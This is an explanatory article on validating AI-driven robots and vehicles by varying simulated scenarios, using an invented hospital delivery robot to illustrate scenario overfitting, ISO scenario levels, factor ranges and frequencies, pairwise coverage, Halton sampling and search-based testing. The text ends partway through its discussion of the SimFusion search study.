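# Varying the Simulated Environment When Validating an AI System, So That One Scenario Does Not Decide the Result

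## What the method does and which kinds of overfitting it addresses

Varied simulation tests an AI system before it is deployed by running it in many versions of a simulator, a program that imitates the place where the system will operate. A simulator is easy to change, since editing a few lines can narrow a corridor, stop a lift or double the size of a customer database. Testers vary the simulator because a system that has run in only one version may succeed there for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

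In an invented example, a robot carries medicines and linen around a hospital. Its makers develop it in a simulated copy of one hospital, where it completes 97% of its runs. They then vary the copy by moving the lifts, narrowing some corridors, dimming the lights, leaving beds in new places and adding visitors who walk against the flow. The robot must still bring the load to the right ward within the time allowed, without touching anyone. It completes 74% of its runs across the altered hospitals.

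Each of these hospitals is a scenario, meaning one simulated situation in which the starting state, the conditions and the other actors' behavior are all specified. An altered hospital counts as a variant of the original because the task and the test of success stayed the same. If the makers had also halved the time allowed, the drop from 97% to 74% would be much harder to interpret. The meaning of "scenario" differs a little between fields. In *RoboVAST*, a framework for testing mobile robots in simulation, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) also treat the task and the robot's own settings as parts of the scenario, and they call a scenario "concrete" once every value in it is set.

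The makers are validating the robot, which means checking that the complete system does what its users need in its intended setting. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the narrower job of tuning a model on a "validation set" of data kept back from training. The robot's vision model could do very well on such a set and the robot could still get stuck in front of a lift.

The contrast between the two percentages is easier to handle as a formula. Write $J(\pi, s)$ for the probability that system $\pi$ succeeds in scenario $s$. It is a probability because sensor noise and timing make runs differ even when the scenario does not. Testing in the original hospital $s_0$ estimates

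$$J(\pi, s_0) = 0.97,$$

while testing across altered hospitals estimates an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[J(\pi, s)] = \sum_s p_D(s)\, J(\pi, s) = 0.74.$$

$D$ is the scenario distribution, meaning the set of possible scenarios and the probability $p_D(s)$ of drawing each. Another ten thousand runs in the original hospital would give a more precise estimate of the first number but no information about the second.

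The average also doesn't show how performance varies between hospitals. A figure of 74% could come from a robot that succeeds about three times in four everywhere, or from one that succeeds 97% of the time in roughly 76% of hospitals and never in the rest. The average depends on $D$ too. If the testers drew the original hospital four times in five and an altered one otherwise, the same robot would score about 92%.

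Pasch and colleagues tested a navigating robot in 5,480 configurations, running each one twenty times, for more than 1,800 hours of simulated operation. The repetitions let them distinguish systematic failures from flukes, and the range of configurations guards against conclusions they call "locally valid but globally misleading". The configurations varied routes, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings, but used only five indoor maps. Five maps is a small sample for judging how the robot would perform in new buildings, however many runs are done on each map.

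### What overfits, and to what

Scenario overfitting is good performance that depends on features of the development scenarios and disappears when those features change. The robot's 23-point drop suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it, since some of the altered hospitals may be harder for any robot. Overfitting can arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

The most familiar kind is overfitting to the training scenarios. If every corridor in the training hospital has the same width, a turn learned by rote works as well as one guided by the sensors, so training does not favour using the sensors. The robot then learns habits that fit one building. A hand-tuned system can also overfit when an engineer adjusts its braking distance until it copes with one corner.

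The developers' choices can overfit to the validation scenarios even if the robot never learns anything from them. Suppose the team has ten versions, all of which would succeed in 74% of altered hospitals over the long run, and tries each in a hundred scenarios. If the versions' results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 81% on average through luck alone, and the team will pick that version and report its score. Reusing the same tests for every later version gives such luck more chances to accumulate. One answer is *continual validation*. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out statistical analyses, proposes freezing each new version before simulating the data that will test it.

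Lastly, both the system and the team's choices can overfit to the simulator. Suppose the simulated visitors always step aside within a second. The robot may learn to rely on this, and the team may prefer whichever version of the robot relies on it most. Changing the floor plan will not expose the problem, because the visitors behave the same way on every floor plan. Software agents, which are programs that do tasks by using tools such as a web browser, face a similar risk. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of such agents, lists overfitting to benchmark artifacts among the hazards of simulated environments.

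The three routes add up in a simple way. Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be success in the training scenarios, $J_{\text{val}}$ success in the scenarios that guided the team's choices, $J_{\text{fresh}}$ success in new scenarios from the same simulator, and $J_{\text{real}}$ success in real hospitals. Then

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{real}} = (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{val}}) + (J_{\text{val}} - J_{\text{fresh}}) + (J_{\text{fresh}} - J_{\text{real}}).$$

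Suppose the invented robot scores 97% in training, 81% in the scenarios that the team used to pick it, 74% in fresh ones and 68% in real wards. Of the 29 points lost, 16 are lost between training and validation, 7 come from the team's selection and 6 are lost on leaving the simulator. This split assumes that the sets of scenarios match. If the fresh hospitals are harder than the validation hospitals, some of the 7 points are due to difficulty rather than selection. Varied simulation can measure the first two differences, but measuring the last requires evidence from outside the simulator.

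That last difference can also have two causes. The system may be fitted to the simulator's errors, or the simulator may be wrong in a way that nobody has exploited, in which case the system will still do worse in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one, which covers both. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, retell a case where the two causes are hard to distinguish. A team prepared a learning system to run a radio on the International Space Station. They tested it at length on the ground in an emulated environment and used those tests to choose many of its settings. Conditions on the station were so harsh that the team could carry out only some of the planned experiments, and the system did not cope. The settings may have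 fitted the emulator too closely, or the emulator may never have contained such conditions. Paleyes and colleagues conclude more generally that simulation rests on its developers' assumptions and cannot fully replace real-world testing.

### Finding overfitting and preventing it

Validating the robot in varied scenarios reveals overfitting but does not change the robot. If the makers record the 74% score and ship the robot anyway, the hospitals get the same robot they would have got without the test. Validation prevents overfitting, or at least keeps an overfitted system out of use, only when somebody acts on the result.

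Developers can respond during training by adding altered hospitals to the training scenarios, so that the robot can't succeed by memorizing a turn. During selection, they can prefer a version whose score drops little outside the original hospital, such as one that scores 90% there and 85% elsewhere. At release, they can hold the robot back or offer it only to hospitals that closely resemble the first one, which leaves the overfitting in place but limits the harm it does. If they use the altered hospitals for training or selection, those hospitals are no longer unseen, so a good score on them is weaker evidence that the robot will work in new ones.

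In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) worked with ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots. They started from five hand-made scenarios, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces. They then used a search program to move, resize and turn the obstacles to find arrangements that brought the robot closer to a collision. In the resulting tests, one experimental navigation algorithm reached its goal 40.3% of the time, and a newer one 71.2%.

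Neither figure estimates how often the robot would succeed in a real plant, because the search was designed to find failures and its scenarios don't follow a realistic distribution. The comparison also somewhat favors the newer algorithm, because the search targeted the older one's weaknesses. The search did, however, expose failures that hand-made tests had missed.

The next use of the method came closer to preventing overfitting. Over six months, ANYbotics engineers generated three sets of tests for the navigation software they were then shipping, identified its main deficiencies so that they could improve the next version, and ran the same tests on four candidates for that release. The results informed both the design of the new version and the choice among candidates. Eight engineers who answered a survey said the tool had uncovered deficiencies that manual methods missed and had helped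 them compare versions. The company kept the performance figures confidential, so the only published evidence that its robots navigate better as a result is what the engineers reported. The developers' choices could also overfit to the tests, since all four candidates were judged on the same ones, though the small number of candidates limits this risk.

### Simulation among the methods of validation

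*Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) covers 90 papers that validated a practical system in a reasonably realistic setting. They were selected from 1,164 papers found by searching four databases, the last in March 2020. Simulation appeared in 31 of the 90, most of them about robots or cars. Trials, in which people use the system in its real environment or a close copy, were more common, appearing in 55. The other methods were checks on the AI model alone and, rarely, the opinion of outside experts.

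Thirteen papers combined methods, and every combination included a trial. Twenty papers therefore relied on simulation alone. A reader cannot tell from those papers how much of each system's success was due to the simulator.

Myllyaho and colleagues also found 14 papers (13 by the count in their conclusion) with some method for use after deployment, such as monitors that raise an alarm when a component fails, or backup controllers that take over in danger. They call this group "continuous validation". It differs from the continual validation described above, which tests each version before it goes into use.

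They sorted the simulations by how much of the real system takes part:

| Kind | What is real | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual (18 papers) | At most the software | A virtual self-driving car replaces one vehicle in a reconstructed traffic situation, and the simulator reports any breach of its safety rules |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (4 papers) | Some physical components | A physical steering wheel turns in response to a traffic simulator, and its angle shows whether the car would keep its lane |
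| System-in-the-loop (9 papers) | The whole system, in an artificial setting | A drone hovers in a laboratory while it follows a virtual cow |

The kinds of simulation differ in how freely testers can vary them. In a fully virtual simulation, testers can add a new hospital by creating a new file, and they can run a thousand hospitals in parallel on rented computers. If the test includes a physical component, such as a steering wheel, it has to run in real time, and the number of parallel runs is limited by how many of those components the laboratory has. If the whole robot drives around a mock ward, someone has to rearrange the ward for each new layout. Varied validation depends on changing the environment easily and repeatedly, which is mostly practical in fully virtual simulation. However, fully virtual simulation also leaves the most room for simulator errors.

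A more physical test also misses some problems. In one system-in-the-loop study in the review, a care-home robot performed set tasks in a laboratory, such as entering a room and recognising a person. The robot's invitation to "touch me" caused no trouble there, but in later trials people touched it all over instead of on its screen.

Myllyaho and colleagues remark that researchers presented many simulators, especially virtual ones, with only one or two example cases. They suspect that good simulators were hard to find or did not satisfy researchers at the time. The remark is discouraging for varied validation, since one or two cases are close to the invented robot's single hospital. However, it describes research papers up to early 2020, and they warn against assuming that the review's counts reflect industry practice.

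Newer surveys suggest that simulation is common and systematic variation less so. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) mapped 247 papers on robot testing and found 43 mainly about testing in simulation and 13 mainly about testing in the real world. These counts are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures, which seem to show the opposite, because the older review recorded how researchers had validated a system they had built, while the newer one classified papers by the aspect of testing they were about.

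Code is better evidence of everyday practice than papers are. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined 141 open-source projects containing robot control software. They found signs of testing in simulation in 78, counting even the mere presence of simulator files. Only one project supplied predefined scenarios for repeated evaluation, which were three paths for the robot to follow: a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line. In the others, the developers seem to have started the simulator and watched what the robot did. Such a study would miss unpublished tests, and open-source projects are a poor guide to practice at companies with safety departments.

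For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one specialist at each of nine driving companies in six countries. Nearly all described tests ranging from pure models through software and hardware to the whole vehicle, with simulation used for dangerous scenarios and for covering large numbers of scenarios. Interviewees used the results to decide whether a system could move on, judging by requirements, measures of performance and coverage, and their own experience where the boundary was unclear. One described release in stages, each with a mileage target.

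Several of the firms keep adding scenarios from road data and generators. None of the nine interviewees could point to an established method for deciding when the scenarios cover enough of what happens on the road or resemble it closely enough. The researchers had recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts.

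## Choosing what to vary and what to keep fixed

The hospital robot's 74% score in altered hospitals was an average over a scenario distribution $D$, which the robot's makers had to choose. They need to turn a description of real hospitals into a set of simulated ones, each with a probability, using a method that another engineer could check. Most published procedures for this come from the car industry. Much of their content also applies to robots and, with different factors such as file formats and tool errors, to software agents.

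### Describing where the system will work

Testers of automated vehicles usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which the makers intend the system to operate. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts these conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and surfaces), environmental conditions (weather, light, wireless connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The hospital robot's makers might write that it works indoors, on level floors, in corridors at least 1.6 metres wide, by day and by night.

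Because the ODD describes the product, a maker can make its tests easier by narrowing the ODD. ISO 34503 therefore has a second term, the *target operational domain*, for the conditions where the system will actually work. If a customer's hospital has a corridor 1.4 metres wide, the hospital's target domain extends beyond the robot's ODD. ISO calls for extra safety measures in such cases, and the hospital might keep the robot out of that corridor. It seems best to set test ranges by measuring real hospitals and to use the ODD to decide which of the resulting scenarios the robot has to pass.

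### From words to exact values

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of scenario for turning a description in words into something a simulator can run. In their example, the *functional* scenario is a sentence about a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a bend. The *logical* scenario gives ranges for the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles, and expresses "follows" as the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. The *concrete* scenario fixes one value from each range, and it is the only one of the three that a simulator can run.

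The hospital version might begin as "the robot passes a parked bed while a visitor approaches". The logical scenario could then include a corridor width of 1.6 to 3.0 metres and a visitor speed of 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. A concrete scenario might use a width of 1.8 metres and a speed of 1.1 metres per second.

Menzel and colleagues made probabilities optional in logical scenarios. Without them, a logical scenario describes what can happen but not how often, so it doesn't define $D$ and testers can't compute an average from it. Testers who sample uniformly from each range have still chosen a distribution, perhaps unintentionally.

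ISO later adopted these levels and added a fourth. CCAM Taxonomy's *Concrete scenario* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows ISO's vocabulary standard, ISO 34501 (2022), gives the order as functional, abstract, logical and concrete. The *abstract* level restates the functional level's sentence in a formal language that a computer can process, without specifying numbers. Two companion standards, also from 2022, cover the evaluation process (ISO 34502) and hazards that arise even though no part has broken (ISO 21448). ISO is revising ISO 21448 and opened the working-draft stage in July 2026.

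### Listing the factors

A factor is anything about the environment that the testers decide to vary. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes two ways to find factors. Analysts can start from the possible situations and ask what in them raises the risk, mostly ignoring how the particular system works. The resulting list can be used for several products, which suits regulators. Analysts can also start from the system and ask what would disrupt it. For example, they might choose glass walls as a factor for a robot that steers by laser scanner, and glare for one that steers by camera.

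*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar division. AMLAS, a University of York procedure for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough for its setting, tells developers to consider variation within the domain (such as differences between patients), variation from outside influences (such as weather or sensor limits), and variation suggested by the technology's known failings.

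For the robot, suppose the makers settle on eight factors and give each of them four levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Corridor width | 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 or 3.0 metres |
| Lighting | daylight, full electric light, dimmed for the night, emergency lights |
| Floor | dry vinyl, wet vinyl, carpet, newly polished vinyl |
| Beds parked along the route | 0, 1, 3 or 6 |
| People along the route | none, a few, a steady flow, a crowd |
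| How people react to the robot | step aside at once, step aside late, stand still, walk towards it |
| Wait for the lift | 0, 30, 120 or 300 seconds |
| Wireless connection | strong, weak, interrupted for ten seconds, absent on one floor |

The sixth factor is included because the simulated visitors always stepped aside within a second. Parked beds are hard to classify as static or dynamic, since a nurse may wheel one away during the run. Similarly, ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) classifies a tree as normally static, but as dynamic in a test of how a car responds when the tree falls.

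AMLAS also offers a way to check the finished list. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be, and to justify the specification in writing. They wrote this for the data behind a learned model, but relevance and completeness also apply directly to the choice of scenarios. Relevance means that the data match the intended setting. In one of their examples, X-ray images for a diagnostic system must resemble those from the types of machine used in UK hospitals. Likewise, the simulated robot's camera should be at the same height as the real robot's. Completeness means that the data span each dimension along which the setting varies. In their example, a vehicle that drives at all hours needs data from sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and urban roads lit by street lights.

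A complete set in this sense is complete only with respect to the dimensions that somebody wrote down.

### Setting the ranges

If a range is too narrow, overfitting can stay hidden. Suppose the robot has learned a turn that works in any corridor wider than 1.9 metres. Testers who vary the width between 2.0 and 3.0 metres will see it succeed every time and conclude that it copes with varied corridors, but it will get stuck in every hospital with a 1.7-metre corridor. Ranges tend to be narrow when testers take them from the data they already have.

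An example in AMLAS illustrates the danger, probably by accident. For a model that predicts life expectancy in patients with liver failure, Hawkins and colleagues suggest data that "as a minimum" include bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. Bilirubin is a waste product that the liver clears from the blood, and these figures look like the normal range in micromoles per litre. Patients with liver failure often have far higher levels, so a team that treated this minimum as the full range would leave out many of the sickest patients.

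The opposite error is to include conditions that the system will never meet. Suppose the testers draw widths evenly between 1.0 and 3.0 metres, although no customer has a corridor narrower than 1.6, so that 30% of their scenarios are unrealistically narrow. Version A of the robot succeeds in 95% of the realistic corridors and 20% of the others. It scores

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 72.5\%,$$

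and fails a test that requires 80%, although it would do well in any customer's hospital. The makers may also choose the wrong version. A slower and more cautious version B, which succeeds in 88% of the realistic corridors and 60% of the others, scores 79.6%. The makers would prefer B, which performs worse than A in every corridor that either will ever enter.

Testers can still use the extreme scenarios. ISO recommends labeling each scenario as inside, at or outside the boundary of the ODD, and regards tests outside it as important because people may use a system where it wasn't designed to work. But the right behavior is different outside the boundary. A robot that meets a 1.0-metre corridor, for example, passes if it stops and calls for help. These scenarios are therefore not variants of the delivery task, and their results should not go into the same average.

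### Estimating frequencies and recording dependencies

Some frequencies are already on record. A hospital's lift controller may log waiting times, the visiting hours are public, and a few days of counting would show how often beds stand in the corridors. For vehicles, testers can use traffic recordings and weather records. ISO 34502 includes an annex on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges. Where data are missing, testers use engineering judgment, and they should mark those entries as judgment so that somebody can replace them later.

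Real records can still give the wrong frequencies. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had very high reported accuracy. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. The hospital robot has the same problem if all its frequencies come from the hospital where its makers developed it. Logs from five or ten other hospitals would help more than a longer log from that one.

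When nobody knows a frequency, the testers can find out whether it matters. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of runs without parked beds and in 50% of runs with them. If a fraction $q$ of real runs involves parked beds, its overall success is

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.9 - 0.4q.$$

The makers think $q$ is between 10% and 40%, which puts the success rate between 74% and 86%. With a threshold of 80%, the decision depends on whether $q$ is below 25%, so it would be worth sending someone to count beds. If the whole range of success rates were above the threshold, a rough guess at $q$ would be enough. When even a rough range for $q$ is impossible to give, it is more honest to report the 90% and 50% success rates separately, without an average.

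Rare scenarios can also be worth testing. In ISO's *Scenario evaluation and test case generation*, testers assess scenarios by how critical and complex they are as well as by how often they occur. A fire alarm during a delivery is rare, but it is worth testing because the robot must not block the exit.

The factors also depend on one another, so a generator that draws each one separately will produce combinations that don't occur, such as a snowstorm at 35°C. Menzel and colleagues allow for two kinds of dependency. A numeric condition rules out some combinations. For example, an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes. A correlation makes some combinations more likely than others, as with lane width and curve radius.

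Ignoring dependencies distorts the distribution in both directions. Suppose that 30% of the robot's runs take place under dimmed night lighting, that 20% meet a crowd and that 10% meet a wet floor. Drawn independently, 6% of the simulated runs would have a crowd at night and 3% a wet floor at night. But the hospital admits no visitors at night, and the cleaners mop only then. The true figures are 0% and 10%, so the simulation wastes runs on an impossible situation and includes less than a third of the runs it should on a slippery floor in poor light. Testers can avoid this by drawing the lighting first and the other factors in the light of it:

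$$p_D(\text{light}, \text{people}, \text{floor}) = p(\text{light})\; p(\text{people} \mid \text{light})\; p(\text{floor} \mid \text{light}).$$

The formula assumes that once the lighting is known, also knowing the number of people would not help predict the floor. The testers should record this assumption with their other judgments.

### Fixing the task and the test of success

As well as choosing what to vary, the makers have to write down what stays the same: the robot must bring the load to the right ward within, say, fifteen minutes, without touching anyone. They need to word this carefully because thousands of runs will depend on it. For example, they have to decide whether brushing a trolley that a visitor is pushing counts as touching someone. AMLAS raises the same issue in its discussion of accuracy. To judge whether a system located a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, someone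 must first decide which point of the pedestrian to measure from.

If the test stays fixed, some variants may be impossible for any robot to pass. For example, if a lift takes twenty minutes to come, no wheeled robot can deliver within fifteen, so including that lift lowers every version's score without revealing anything about them.

ISO 34502, a standard for limited-access highways, describes two usual forms of safety target. One is a limit on a rate, such as no occurrences of a certain hazardous behavior in a given number of hours of test operation. The other is a reference model, which requires the system to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. A rate means little unless the scenarios occur in the test about as often as on the road, which is a problem when those frequencies are uncertain. Testers can apply a reference model to one scenario at a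 time, and the system isn't penalized for impossible variants, since the reference driver fails them too. However, somebody has to build and defend a model of the competent driver, or of the competent porter in the hospital.

### Covering every pair of values

Eight factors with four levels each give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations. If each takes ten minutes of simulated time and the testers repeat it twenty times, as in the RoboVAST experiments, the full set amounts to about 25 years of simulated operation. Many teams would settle for less, and one common compromise is to require that every *pair* of values appear together in at least one scenario. There are 28 ways to choose two factors out of eight and 16 ways to combine their levels:

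$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 28 \times 16 = 448.$$

Each scenario contains one value of every factor, so it covers 28 pairs. Dividing 448 by 28 gives a minimum of 16 scenarios, but 16 can cover all pairs only when there are at most five such factors. For eight factors, a known design covers every pair exactly twice in 32 scenarios. Running each scenario twenty times gives 640 runs, or a little over four days of simulated time.

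Such a set exposes the robot to every problem that one or two listed values can cause. If the robot gets lost whenever the floor is wet and the light is dim, two of the 32 scenarios will contain both conditions. Repeating the scenarios still matters, because if the combination causes a failure only one time in five, there is a 64% chance that running each of the two scenarios once will not reveal the problem. A failed run contains 28 pairs of values, so the testers need further runs to find out which pair was responsible.

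Scenarios that cover every pair of values can still miss a problem that requires three. For example, the robot may be able to pass a bed parked in a narrow corridor, but not if a visitor is standing still beside the bed. The eight factors have $56 \times 64 = 3{,}584$ triples of values, and each scenario contains 56 of them, so 32 scenarios can cover at most half. Testers can choose to cover every triple instead, but this takes at least 64 scenarios and in practice more.

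A problem can also fall between the chosen levels. If the robot hesitates only at widths near 1.8 metres, tests at 1.6 and 2.0 metres will miss it. Menzel and colleagues mention two older techniques for picking levels. One takes a single value from each group of values that should produce the same behavior, and the other adds values at the edges of the groups. They caution that such combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but do not establish what coverage would be meaningful.

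When some settings can't occur together, the testers have to rebuild the set of scenarios with that restriction. If crowds at night are impossible, for example, the number of pairs falls to 447, but the testers can't just delete the scenarios that contain the impossible pair, because each one also covers 27 other pairs.

The share of the 32 scenarios that the robot passes does not estimate its success rate in hospitals, because the design gives every level equal weight and so puts the robot under emergency lighting a quarter of the time. Covering pairs is a way to look for problems, but estimating an average over $D$ requires scenarios drawn or weighted according to their probabilities.

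### Factors that nobody listed

Suppose one hospital in five has polished steel lift doors. The robot's laser scanner registers the reflection as a second corridor, and the robot never gets past the doors. None of the eight factors describes the lift doors, which are all painted grey in the simulator.

Write $x$ for the listed factors, $u$ for the finish of the doors and $u_0$ for grey paint. The testers want

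$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\,[J(\pi, x, u)], \quad \text{but they estimate} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[J(\pi, x, u_0)].$$

If the second quantity is 74% and the robot fails in every hospital with steel doors, the first is about 59%. More draws of $x$ make the estimate of 74% more precise but don't move it closer to 59%. Covering every pair or triple, or running all 65,536 combinations, doesn't help either, because the doors are grey in every run.

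*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) argues that many automated systems work in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely. Such an environment contains conditions that the designers did not or could not know about, and it changes after the design is finished. The paper's examples of sensor trouble include manhole covers that produce false radar reflections, much like the lift doors. ISO similarly says that in any practical case the ODD "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything in the target domain.

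The driving standards do address unknown scenarios. A scenario can be unknown because nobody had thought a combination of listed factors dangerous, or because it involves a factor nobody listed. ISO 34502 suggests varying the properties of known hazardous scenarios to uncover unknown ones. This can reveal the first kind, such as the visitor beside the bed, but it will miss the problem with the doors unless somebody has already made their finish adjustable. A simulator built from scans of real wards might include steel doors without anyone listing them, but it would also need to model how a laser reflects off steel.

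New factors have to come from outside the list. Analysts can ask what else confuses a laser scanner. The makers can walk through hospitals they have not yet modelled, or run small trials. Such trials showed the makers of the care-home robot that people would touch it all over. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) extends the work into the operation phase, using field monitoring to look for hazards that earlier analysis missed. After a report about the doors, the makers can add door finish as a ninth factor. Giving it four levels raises the number of pairs from 448 to 576, which still fit into 32 scenarios.

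## Generating the variants

The robot's makers now have a list of factors, a range for each, and estimates of how often the values occur and combine. They can use these to generate simulated hospitals in several ways, and the right one depends on what they want to know. Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021): finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A method that works well for one of these tasks may work badly for another.

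### Random sampling

In random sampling, a program draws a scenario from $D$, lighting first and then the factors that depend on it. It runs the robot, records the result and starts again. The share of successful runs directly estimates the success rate over $D$, so random sampling is the natural choice when the makers want that rate.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If a hospital runs on emergency lighting during 1% of deliveries, 200 random scenarios will include about two such deliveries. If one delivery in 10,000 ends in a collision, 200 random scenarios have a 98% chance of containing no collisions. In a 2023 NASA presentation, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino call direct sampling inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

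Random draws also miss some pairs of factor values. The designed set of 32 scenarios covered all 448 pairs. If the testers had instead picked every value in 32 scenarios at random, with equal probability, they would have missed about 57 pairs on average. They would need about 166 random scenarios to be 99% sure of missing none.

### Systematic coverage

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) is a framework for testing autonomous driving systems, and it is designed to leave no large gaps in coverage. The tester writes a short program that describes the road, the weather and the other road users, and leaves some values open. An open value can be a choice from a list, such as two or four lanes, or a number from a range, such as the density of fog.

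For factors whose values come from lists, Paracosm aims to include every combination of values of any $k$ factors, where $k=2$ gives the pairwise coverage already described. It draws tests at random until it has enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so doubling the number of factors adds a fixed number of tests.

A range contains infinitely many values, so no set of tests can include them all. Paracosm measures the largest hole instead. If each factor's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the *dispersion* of a set of tests $A$ is

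$$\text{dispersion}(A) = \max\{\text{vol}(B) : B \text{ is a box that contains no test in } A\}.$$

Paracosm keeps the untested ranges small by using Halton sequences, which place each new value in a gap left by earlier ones. For corridor widths between 1.6 and 3.0 metres, such a sequence could begin 2.3, 1.95, 2.65, 1.775, 2.475. Other factors use the same method with a different spacing, so that the values don't rise and fall together.

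Majumdar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a pedestrian who steps into the road. They varied the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off. With 100 random tests, the largest empty rectangle covered 9.2% of the space, and the car hit the pedestrian in 7 tests. With 100 Halton tests, the largest empty rectangle covered 4.1%, and there were 10 collisions. The smaller rectangle is expected mathematically, but the difference between 7 and 10 collisions could easily be chance.

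Another of their experiments shows why the criteria for success need care before anyone generates hundreds of variants. The same kind of network had to make a car follow another through varying amounts of fog. The car had no collisions in 49 tests with dense fog and 12 in 51 tests with thinner fog. But in 15 of the dense-fog tests it covered less than five metres in fifteen seconds. Majumdar and colleagues had also required the car to make progress. If they had counted only collisions, dense fog would have looked like the safest condition.

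### Procedural generation from rules

Unlike the methods so far, which fill in values on a fixed list, a procedural generator draws new floor plans by following construction rules. For a hospital, it might choose the number of wards, place them along corridors, add lifts and doors, and check that the robot can reach every ward. Each new random seed gives another building. Pasch and colleagues had only five maps for their 5,480 configurations, and a procedural generator could have supplied hundreds.

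Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed 6,122 generated driving tests, selected at random from more than 32,000. Each test begins as a list of points, which the simulator joins into a smooth line with a lane on each side. The test then checks whether the car stays in its lane. Three generators built for a competition produced the roads. The competition's rules required each road to be continuous, stay inside the map and never cross itself.

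Those rules make the roads drivable, but they also exclude junctions and roundabouts, so generating another 32,000 roads would not add any. Similarly, a hospital generator that can build only straight corridors will never produce a curved one.

The rules also create a distribution of scenarios that nobody chose. Suppose the hospital generator discards every floor plan with an unreachable ward, and large plans fail this check more often than small ones. The remaining hospitals will be smaller on average than the makers intended. The makers can compare the finished plans with real ones and correct the mix of sizes, but only if they notice the problem.

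### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces a simulator's hand-written rules with a neural network trained on recordings. The network takes the last few moments of sensor data and the robot's next action, and predicts what the sensors will pick up next. Repeating the prediction produces a whole run. Testers make a variant by changing the starting image or the instructions, for example by asking for the same ward at night. This saves them from having to model the beds, the reflections or how visitors walk by hand.

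Other learned generators produce movements rather than images. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, describe NeuralNDE, a deep-learning framework whose simulated traffic is meant to match how often events and driving behaviors occur on real roads. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DoFuzz, which builds scenarios from traffic patterns and from trajectories learned from real driving data. It runs scenarios with unfamiliar behavior first.

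Testers need to check that the model's output is plausible, and watching it is not enough, because a convincing video can have the timing wrong. They can compare the distributions of simulated and real behavior. For traffic, these include speeds, gaps between vehicles, and how and when drivers give way at roundabouts. Testers can also start the model from the opening seconds of a recording that was not in its training data, give it the actions the real robot took, and compare the predicted ending with what happened. Simple rules can detect beds that vanish or visitors who walk through walls.

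World models also make it harder to change one thing at a time. If the testers ask for dimmer lights and the model also narrows the corridor, they can't tell which change made the robot fail. And the checks are weakest for rare events. Ten thousand hours of ward recordings may include only two fire alarms, which is too few to train the model on or to compare its output with.

### Search-based testing

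Search-based testing uses an optimizer to look for scenarios in which the system fails. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Propose a batch of scenarios, perhaps twenty, spread across the ranges.
2. Simulate each one.
3. Score how close the robot came to failing, for example by its smallest distance from any person.
4. Take the scenarios with the worst scores, mix their values and alter them slightly to make the next batch.
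5. Repeat until time runs out, and return every scenario in which the robot failed.

The score in step 3 makes this a search. Suppose the robot passes a visitor at 0.9 metres in a wide corridor, at 0.4 metres in a narrow one, and at 0.5 metres when the visitor steps aside late. All three runs are successes, so a record of passes and failures would not help the optimizer choose the next variant. The distances suggest combining a narrow corridor with a visitor who steps aside late.

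Paracosm includes a small version of this loop. In the pedestrian experiment, Majumdar and colleagues ran 85 Halton tests, took the five that scored highest for collision speed, and tried three alterations of each. The share of failing tests rose from 10% with Halton sampling alone to 20%. Much of the increase comes from repeatedly altering scenarios that had already failed.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran larger searches on Autoware Mini, driving software that the University of Tartu uses on an experimental car. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The search varied the speeds of both and the distance at which the pedestrian set off, generating variants in batches of twenty for three hours. Each test in the detailed simulator took about half a minute, so the researchers added a faster, cruder one. They trained a classifier to predict when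 the two simulators would agree on the result, and used the detailed one only when the classifier did not confidently predict agreement.

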